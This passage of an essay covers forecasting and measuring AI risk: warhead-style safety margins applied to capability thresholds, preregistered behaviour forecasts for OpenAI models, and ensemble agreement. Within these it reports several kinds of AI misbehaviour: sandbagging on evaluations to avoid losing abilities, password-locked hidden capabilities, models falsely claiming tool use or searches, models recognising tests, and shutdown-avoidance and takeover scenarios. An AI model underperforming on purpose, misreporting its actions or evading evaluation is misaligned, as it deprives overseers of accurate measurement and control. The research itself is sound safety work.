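Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The equation gives the rate at which each memory spreads or dies out, and so which word wins.

This closely follows the reactor method of measuring the parts, checking the model on small wholes, and then calculating the large one. It also shows why results from a small group can mislead. For one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred the first, and only groups of six or more came to favour the second. Above a certain group size the same word always won, but that size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

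The method works because the agents have only two choices and a short memory. Nobody could list every state of an agent that reads documents and writes programs, so researchers would need a simpler description that still predicts its behaviour. Reactor engineers could also build the crucial passage at full size, because they could leave out the nuclear fuel. The closest equivalent for AI might be a full-size group of agents in a simulated world. This would be safe only if the agents could not affect anything outside the simulation, and informative only if they treated it as real.

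## Safety margins between measured capability and danger

An engineer who can't say exactly where something will fail can still keep it well away from failure. A bridge designed to carry twice its heaviest expected load will stand even if its engineers know the strength of its steel only roughly. Weapons scientists have turned this practice into a formal method for judging warheads they can't explode. AI companies have begun to use a looser version, in which a model has to stay below its thresholds rather than exceed them as a warhead must.

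### How weapons scientists measure a margin

The US weapons laboratories began developing the method in 2001 and call it quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. They divide a nuclear explosion into stages called gates, each of which the weapon must pass for the next to work. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the method in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), which compares a gate to the spark in a petrol engine. The spark must reach a certain energy to ignite the fuel, but making it stronger than that changes almost nothing.

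Far from such a cliff, a small input error causes a roughly proportional output error, so engineers can add up the errors. Near the cliff, adding them up no longer works, so engineers measure the distance to the cliff instead.

The National Academies committee that considered the replacement warhead used a detonator as its example. The detonator needs 100 volts, and tests of many detonators show that this varies by no more than 5 volts. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin *M* is the distance between the two best estimates, and the uncertainty *U* is the sum of the two errors:

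- *M* = 150 − 100 = 50 volts
- *U* = 10 + 5 = 15 volts
- *M*/*U* = 50/15 = 3.3

In the worst case, the system supplies 140 volts to a detonator that needs 105, which leaves 35 volts to spare. Any ratio above 1 leaves something to spare, if the error ranges are right.

Eardley and colleagues subtract *U* when calculating the margin, so their *M* for this detonator would be 35 volts and their ratio 2.3. By their convention, any ratio above zero is enough if the errors have firm limits.

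Few gates are this easy to measure. Nobody can test the nuclear stages of a warhead hundreds of times, so the laboratories estimate most margins with computer simulations adjusted to fit past explosions. The committee notes that those explosions rarely took place near thresholds, which adds to the uncertainty about where they are.

### How large the margin has to be

Errors often have no firm limit, and the chance of failure then depends on how common extreme errors are. If *U* is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio of 2 by the JASON convention puts the cliff three standard deviations away, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 740. Eardley and colleagues consider this better than a weapon needs, though probably not good enough for a car engine.

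They warn that the ratio must be far larger if the distribution has long tails. Their example is the Lorentzian distribution, which also has a central hump but produces extreme values much more often. If *U* is the half-width of that hump, the chance of failure at the same distance is about 1 in 10. The cliff would have to be about 236 times *U* away to bring the chance back down to 1 in 740. They say that in everyday life people describe a long tail as the chance that something is "broken".

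It also matters whether the uncertainty comes from differences between devices or from ignorance about all of them. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* describes two hypothetical designs. In the first, loose manufacturing makes 10% of devices fail. In the second, the devices are practically identical, and there is a 10% chance that scientists have misjudged a material and none of them work. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99% for the first design but leaves it at 90% for the second.

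Copies of an AI model have identical parameters, so if one copy can cause a catastrophe, all of them can. Doubt about what the model can do is therefore the same kind of doubt as doubt about the second design.

### What reviewers found wrong with the method

The committee gave five criteria for a valid analysis:

- *Complete*: it covers every way the weapon could fail.
- *Connected*: it allows for the effect of one gate on another, since a weapon that barely passes one gate may reach the next in a weaker state.
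- *Validated*: the laboratories have checked it as they would check a simulation.
- *Demonstrated*: they have applied it to a real weapon.
- *Communicated*: the people who rely on it, including the military and Congress, can understand it.

The laboratories had trouble with most of these. Eardley and colleagues called the method highly promising but unfinished, and found that people in the weapons programme disagreed about what it was. Most of the failure modes they looked at had ratios between 2 and 10. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, and its designers chose a change that would raise it greatly, though it would make another component slightly worse. The method is meant to guide such choices, but it can't reveal a failure mode that nobody has listed.

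The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was more critical. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) recounts that the laboratories had said they would trust a weapon only if its margins "significantly" exceeded its uncertainties, but had not defined that word. The two laboratories that design the nuclear parts combined uncertainties differently. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio for a gate, partly because it feared the military would overestimate how formal the method was.

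GAO also faulted the planning, milestones, technical reviews and measures of progress used to manage the work. The laboratories were due to finish in 2014 according to one plan, but in 2010 according to a budget request. The government agency in charge largely accepted that the laboratories needed an agreed approach, but said they were already using the method effectively and deserved more credit than GAO had given them.

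The National Academies committee later found that the laboratories still had no common rule on whether *U* meant one standard deviation or two. If the detonator's errors followed a normal distribution, a ratio of 3.3 would mean a failure chance of about 1 in 2,300 with *U* as one standard deviation, and less than 1 in 10 billion with *U* as two. The committee also found the list of gates incomplete, and expected the method to depend on expert judgement for the foreseeable future.

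Scientists at Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, objected to treating the ratio as the result, because it hides how analysts estimated the uncertainty. In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) insist that the method is not "a number or a set of numbers". The committee thought the ratio most useful for following one weapon over time. For example, as the gas in a warhead ages, designers can use the falling ratio to decide when to replace the gas bottle.

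### A margin for an AI model

Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of hacking ability. Experts believe that a model could do catastrophic damage once it scores about 60, give or take 10. The developers also think that better instructions, better tools or a little more training might raise the model's score by up to 15 points. This is the elicitation gap, the difference between the capability an evaluation brings out and the most the system could do. Then:

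- *M* = 60 − 40 = 20
- *U* = 10 + 15 = 25
- *M*/*U* = 20/25 = 0.8

The model's real ability could be as high as 55 and the danger could begin at 50, so the ratio is below 1 and the model may already be dangerous. The elicitation gap also differs from an error in a voltage because it is almost entirely in one direction. Testers often miss some of what a model can do, but they seldom overestimate its ability.

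The gap between a model's measured capability and what users later achieve with it can be large. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model cheaply, such as giving it tools or having it check its own answers. They estimated that most of these improved performance on relevant tests more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Developers can estimate the gap for a new model from how much the best scores of earlier models rose after release, as users found better ways to work with them.

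Now let the score rise by 3 points a month as the developers release new versions:

| Months from now | Score | *M* | *M*/*U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 46 | 14 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 52 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 58 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 61 | −1 | −0.04 |

A warhead's gas takes years to age, but this margin disappears in less than seven months. The developers therefore have to act well before the score reaches 60. If they test every three months, they should allow for the 9 points the model may gain between tests as well as for the uncertainty:

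60 − 25 − 9 = 26

The score in the example passed 26 between four and five months ago. Even this early alarm depends on steady improvement, so it could fail for an ability that appears suddenly.

### Margins in rules and company policies

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks for something similar. Under its Measure 4.1, a company divides each serious risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. When the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, it has to include a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

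- *The source of the risk*: the model may become more capable after the assessment.
- *The assessment*: testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- *The safeguards*: somebody may get round them or switch them off.

These match the terms in the hypothetical calculation quite well, with safeguards added. But the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate". Companies must describe their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasoning. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, the European Commission can enforce the underlying law from August 2026, including by recalling a model.

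In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. For each level, the company sets a lower alert threshold, meant to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but sped up its work on safeguards.

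Most company policies are much vaguer. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies generally didn't put a number on the risk they would accept or specify the capability at which they would pause development, and without a numerical threshold nobody can calculate how far a model is from it.

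### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI speeding up AI research, does have a number. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects two years of progress at the baseline pace to happen in one year, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models.

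Evidence about earlier models shows that a safety margin can mean little when the uncertainty is large. Zinner reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's private August risk report, a margin of 0.03 below the threshold of 2. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR later made its own estimate for October, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Even if the August figure was ten times as precise as the October range, *U* would be about 0.09 and *M*/*U* only about 0.3.

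In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Acting on an expectation makes sense here for the same reason that using an alert threshold does. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic has admitted that it once did not notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check the expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts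 for future models.

Anthropic chose a speed-up factor of 2 as the point at which to do more, much as a government chooses a speed limit. As far as anyone knows, a speed-up of 2.1 is only slightly more dangerous than one of 1.9.

### Why compute is a poor yardstick

Regulators have often set their thresholds in training compute instead of capability. The EU's AI law, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is an attractive measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and because the figure stays the same even if the model underperforms on a test.

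But compute measures what went into a model, and the same amount produces a more capable model each year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they would fall below California's threshold, yet some of them advanced the frontier. If training methods become ten times as efficient, a limit of 10²⁶ operations allows a model that would once have needed 10²⁷.

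Outsiders can't easily use compute to estimate a margin either, since Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute used for Anthropic's models have usually been too high. He still thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company's total supply may therefore help predict how fast its models will improve, even though the amount used for one model is a poor guide to what that model can do.

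### Where the comparison with warheads fails

Engineers know that the detonator needs 100 volts because they tried many detonators, but nobody has measured the score at which an AI model could cause a catastrophe. For some kinds of harm, researchers can gather partial evidence, for instance by testing whether a model helps volunteers with a harmless laboratory task that resembles making a biological weapon. They have no such trial for taking over a country. In the hypothetical calculation, both the threshold and the "give or take 10" around it were guesses, and the true threshold could be far outside that range.

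The capability level at which a model becomes dangerous can also change, unlike the voltage a detonator needs, which stays the same whatever happens outside the weapon. A model with a given hacking score becomes less dangerous if people repair their software and more dangerous if they connect more power stations to the internet. Researchers would therefore have to measure the defences as well as the model, and repeat the measurements as both changed.

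A model may also underperform on purpose. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet some multiplication problems and let it read a document about how its developers would use the results. It got 99% right when the document gave it a reason to do well, but only 34% when the document said that a high score would lead the developers to remove some of its abilities.

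If a model underperforms in this way, the elicitation gap may be much larger on the tests developers use to decide whether to restrict it than on ordinary tests. An estimate of *U* from the ordinary tests would then be far too low.

Developers can counter this by training the model on the task. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good examples was often enough to bring out the ability without the password. But this method needs people who can supply good examples, and on the most dangerous tasks a model may eventually be better than any of them. The models in the experiment had also learned to hide the ability but not to resist the training that would reveal it.

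Even a perfect measurement of capability does not measure a model's propensity to do harm. But that propensity hardly matters as long as the model is clearly unable to do the harm in question. A warhead fails if it misses any one gate, so its smallest margin is usually the most important. Likewise, a harmful act by an AI needs capability, opportunity, motive and a successful attempt, so reliably preventing any one of these is enough to stop it. Companies therefore have good reason to start with capability, which is the easiest of the four to measure.

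Once a model passes the threshold, its safety depends on the other three. In the hypothetical example, two models that score 70 have the same capability margin of −10, however much their motives differ. Developers could try to define a margin for motive as the distance between the strongest temptation a model resists and the strongest it will meet, but they can't test how it responds to a real chance to take over.

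## Predictions written down before each new model

Developers who can't measure how close a model is to danger can still measure how well they predict models' behaviour. Before a release, they can write down how often they expect the new model to lie, break rules or help with crimes, and after the release they can count how often it does. OpenAI published forecasts of this kind with GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and later checked them against what the model did.

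### Why the date of a prediction matters

Someone who explains a result after seeing it can choose an explanation that fits. Suppose an analyst tries 20 worthless formulas on the behaviour of past models, and each has an independent 5% chance of fitting well by luck. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If she had to name one formula before seeing the data, her chance would be 5%. A reader who sees only the formula that fit can't tell whether she named it beforehand or picked it from the 20 afterwards.

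Preregistration removes the doubt because researchers deposit their prediction with a third party before anyone knows the result, along with a description of the data they will collect and the rule for scoring the prediction. Out-of-sample prediction tests a model on existing data that played no part in building it. This is a weaker safeguard because researchers can look at the score, adjust the model and try again, as Oreskes and colleagues complained that groundwater modellers did.

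Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that when a delivery robot loses a parcel, it matters whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether they can explain it later. They treat predictability as separate from performance. For example, two self-driving cars might both complete 62.5% of their journeys, but if one fails mainly in fog and the other fails unpredictably, the first is much safer to own because its owner can avoid using it in fog.

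### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a forecast given as a probability is the Brier score. If *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score over *N* forecasts is:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a model really has a 70% chance of failing some test. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of:

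0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

If she exaggerates and says 90%, her expected score worsens to 0.25, so it pays to say what she believes.

The Brier score is less useful for rare events. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, a forecaster who says "never" scores 0.001000 and one who gives the exact rate scores 0.000999. A logarithmic score separates them much better. It equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so "never" gets an infinitely bad score the first time the model misbehaves.

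### Staged extrapolation

Test pilots bring a new aircraft up to its top speed in stages. Engineers predict how the wings will vibrate at a speed slightly higher than that of the last flight, the pilot flies at that speed, and the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction before the pilot goes faster. Staged extrapolation applies the same procedure to AI. Researchers predict the result of the next step, take that step, score the prediction, and use the score to choose the size of the following step.

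Much of the benefit comes from measuring again after each step. Suppose forecasts of some rate are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 per step. If the errors were all in the same direction, a forecast ten steps ahead would be wrong by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A developer who measures the rate after every step starts the next forecast from the true value, so the errors don't build up.

The score must also affect what the developer builds next. If a forecast is wrong by a factor of 20, the developer should make only small changes from one model to the next until someone understands why.

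### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes the most thorough attempt so far to forecast a new model's everyday misbehaviour. The researchers took people's conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or claiming to have finished work that wasn't finished. The share of bad answers was the forecast. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking graded the new model's real conversations in the same way.

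Because the replayed conversations are taken from real ones, models rarely classify them as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered three hypotheses:

- *Against no change*: the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, its predecessor.
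- *Against adversarial prompts*: they would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- *No surprises*: no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations.

The forecasts did not beat the assumption of no change. They were closer to the measured rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average logarithmic score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes that assumption hard to beat.

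The simulation's predictions did somewhat better against those from the adversarial prompts, which covered nine of the behaviours, and were closer on six. If neither method were better, each of the nine differences in score would have been equally likely to go either way. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as much as the real result did, so *p* = 24/512 = 0.047. The adversarial prompts were not a very demanding comparison, because the researchers had only three earlier models from which to work out how scores on those prompts related to real rates.

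An automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis of no surprises. A misbehaviour that occurred in 0.00286% of conversations would have appeared about 20 times, and the researchers assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. They have little evidence for that assumption. They found that an audit of a simulated release would have detected "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, but that is only one behaviour, and it was fairly common.

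### How good the forecasts were

Across three releases and 20 behaviours, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 answers, and any method that knows which behaviours are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

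Individual behaviours show more clearly where the simulation helped. These rates are per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating invented facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear. Calculator hacking tripled instead, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

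The simulation did much better on behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where it could be compared with adversarial prompts, which were right in 7. For GPT-5.4, it was also more accurate than assuming no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed this much. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but nobody knows which behaviours will change this much until after the release. A developer with the forecasts for calculator hacking and lying about tools could not have known which one to believe.

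To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but theirs didn't, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated the answers with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed.

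Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the researchers want to forecast, so they had another AI model make up the tools' replies, with access to a copy of the original code and records of past replies. A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

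### Changes made after the release

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they made the new forecasts without seeing the results, but these were not strictly pre-release predictions.

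The researchers then found two mistakes. They had made an error in calculating the estimates from adversarial prompts, and correcting it made those estimates more accurate. They had also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of stating invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Each round of changes affected the result:

| Version | *p* against no change | *p* against adversarial prompts |
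|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after improving the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues accept that the final figure of 0.047 doesn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Readers can check this only because the team preregistered the study and published all three versions. If the team had published only the final version, 0.047 would have looked like a successful prediction.

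Improving the method also makes it harder to build up a record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives new forecasts for that model, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. But it says OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation so much that the real rates were no longer comparable. Reactor engineers avoid this problem by freezing one version of their program before testing it. OpenAI could do the same by running the old version of its simulation alongside the new one for one more release.

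Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the test with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data.

### Predicting misalignment from the training data

Deployment simulation needs a finished model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict misbehaviour before the training that causes it. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmless and some with the kind of narrow flaw that can cause emergent misalignment. They then measured 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. This gave them more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given failure significantly more common.

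They held out the five most capable models and some of the data sets, and built their forecasting methods on the other 12 models, so the test resembled predicting a stronger model's behaviour from that of weaker ones. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score and with AUROC, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure appeared than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

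Leading AI models did little better than guessing when asked directly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict their own behaviour after fine-tuning did slightly worse than chance. The researchers got much better results by splitting the problem up. An AI auditor read the data and wrote a report, from which another step scored how deliberately the data pushed a model towards the failure. A simple statistical formula then combined four numbers:

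- how often this failure had appeared in the training cases
- how strongly the data pushed towards this particular failure
- how strongly it pushed towards whichever failure it encouraged most
- how often the model already gave bad answers of this kind before fine-tuning

This method reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134. The failure appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would give a Brier score of about 0.172 (0.22 × 0.78). The method's score is about a fifth better, a modest improvement.

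The researchers gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it for a forecast. Its AUROC was nearly as high, at 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than predicting 22% every time. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases by risk well but estimated their probabilities poorly. A developer deciding whether to go ahead with a training run needs both a good ranking and accurate probabilities.

The data provided more useful information than the choice of model the researchers trained on it. That is encouraging for predicting stronger models, at least within this range. But the five held-out models, which included GPT-4.1, were well behind the best models of September 2026, and all already existed. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used their method to remove risky examples from ordinary training data, the resulting models usually did better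 on those questions but did not clearly behave better in open-ended conversations.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate some of these risks before seeing any failures.

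A model's answer to a prompt varies from one attempt to the next. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times might get a harmful answer on the next attempt. The prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it gets a harmful answer on any one attempt. For a specific harmful answer, researchers with access to the model can calculate this probability directly, even when the answer is far too rare to show up in repeated attempts.

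Most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts. If developers try more prompts, the worst one they find will be worse, and Jones and colleagues discovered that it gets worse in a regular way. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, it roughly follows:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C*/*n*ᵏ

The researchers estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

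In a hypothetical example, suppose that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the exponent:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² (1 in 100) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ (1 in 10) |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But she could measure the values in the first two rows and infer from them that 100,000 prompts would probably include one that produces a harmful answer a tenth of the time.

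Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast how likely a model was to give the instructions in response to the worst of 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 prompts, the average error was about a factor of 50. They also used multiple-choice questions to forecast how likely a model was to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The average error on these forecasts was 5 percentage points.

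This extrapolates to events that nobody has seen, across two or three orders of magnitude, but only in the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that people will give the model the same sort of prompts as in the test, and they didn't study what happens when the prompts change.

### What a good record is worth

All these results support trusting forecasts about model changes similar to those already made. OpenAI's forecasts covered small updates to one family of models, which much the same people used for much the same things. If the next update is similar, the best guess is that its forecasts will be about as accurate as the last ones.

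A short record of successful forecasts proves little about rare failures. Suppose a developer's forecasts for 20 new models all met their standard. If each forecast had the same chance of failing, this record rules out only failure rates above 14% per model, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. The developer can learn more from the size of the errors than from a count of passes and failures, since forecasts that have never been wrong by more than a factor of 1.2 justify more confidence than forecasts that have barely passed. But OpenAI's record so far includes an error of a factor of 21.

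Good results can also become weaker evidence as models change. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research ran its own tests before Astra's release and found that the model recognised them so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Simulated deployments should have less of this problem, but the graders rely partly on reading a model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

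### Whether the last step can be made smaller

The before-and-after argument implies that the step that first makes a takeover possible will be unlike all the others. Past conversations contain no real opportunity to take over, so a simulation built from them will forecast a rate of zero for every model. Twenty correct forecasts of zero would be no evidence about the twenty-first. Williams and colleagues make a milder version of this point when they say their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

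Developers could divide the step into smaller ones, since they choose both how much more capable to make each model and how much authority to give it. They could let an agent spend £100 without approval, then £1,000, then £10,000, and forecast at each stage how often it will misuse the money. Each stage would resemble the one before, and a wrong forecast would cost a sum they could afford to lose. Barak expects this to happen with his many Bobs, except that here developers would write down a prediction before each promotion.

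Taking smaller steps works well for failures that grow gradually. If an agent misuses 1% of small budgets and 2% of medium ones, developers can extrapolate the trend and have a reason to stop. Smaller steps work much less well against a model that waits until it is likely to succeed, because even a hundred stages would only add more stages with no misuse. They would still help if real models sometimes misbehave before they are likely to succeed, or if developers can keep every model's chance of success low. A record of accurate forecasts can't establish either condition.

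Smaller steps also take longer. OpenAI's researchers sampled GPT-5.4's conversations from the second and third weeks after its release and first looked at the results about six weeks after filing their original forecasts. OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.5 in the same month, so the score on one model had little time to affect the next. Williams and colleagues say that such forecasts can inform the decision to release a model, but they set no rule for what to do after a bad one. A developer who waited six weeks for the score after each of 20 small steps would need more than two years, and a competitor could make the same advance in one large step.

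## What agreement among forecasting models is worth

Nobody can score a forecast of an event that hasn't happened, so people often compare several forecasts and trust them more if they agree. Climate scientists do this for the climate at the end of the century, and AI forecasters do it for the date when AI could automate AI research. AI companies do something similar when they have several AI models grade another model's behaviour. Agreement is less reassuring if the forecasters could all be making the same mistake.

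### Structural uncertainty

Suppose a quantity measures 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. It might be doubling every year, which gives 2ⁿ after *n* years, or it might follow the formula 1 + *n*/2 + *n*²/2, which gives the same three numbers. After ten years the first formula gives 1,024 and the second gives 56. Estimating the growth rate more precisely would not bring the first forecast near 56. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a model has the right form, as distinct from the right parameter values.

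Climate scientists run many models, called an ensemble, with the same assumed emissions. Each research group represents clouds, oceans and ice in its own way, so the spread of results shows roughly how much those choices matter. Scientists also treat agreement among the models as a sign of confidence. Power et al. (2012) follow a convention from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. They put dots on a map where at least 90% of 24 models agree on whether rainfall will rise or fall. If each model's answer were a coin toss, the chance of at least 22 agreeing would be about 1 in 28,000.

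Climate models are not independent of one another. Research groups share data, ideas and even sections of code, and some models are near-duplicates, as Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) describe in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*. This means the spread of an ensemble is not a probability distribution. If 27 of 30 models predict less rain in Spain, the chance of less rain isn't necessarily 90%, because nobody drew those 30 at random from all the models that might be right. All 30 may also leave out the same process. Pirtle et al. (2010) complained that modellers often cited agreement as a reason for confidence, though their field had not evaluated how independent the models were.

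### The effective number of models

Suppose *N* models have errors of the same typical size, with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The error of their average has variance *σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*. With *n* fully independent models it would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

*n* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Thirty models whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 30/15.5, or about 1.9, independent models. Adding another thousand of the same kind would hardly help, since the total can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here. At a correlation of 0.1, 30 models would be worth nearly eight independent ones.

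The formula can overstate how much information an ensemble provides. If every thermometer in a box reads two degrees too high, the readings may still vary independently around that error, and the formula would count each thermometer as a fully independent source. Scientists also need to know the models' errors to estimate *ρ*, and they can't know them for the climate of 2100. Pennell et al., in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, used the twentieth century instead. They found that 24 models provided far less information than 24 independent models would, and that the similarities extended well beyond models from the same research centre.

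### Weighting the models

One response is to give some models more weight than others. Sanderson et al., in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, reward a model for matching observations and penalise it for resembling other models. In simplified form:

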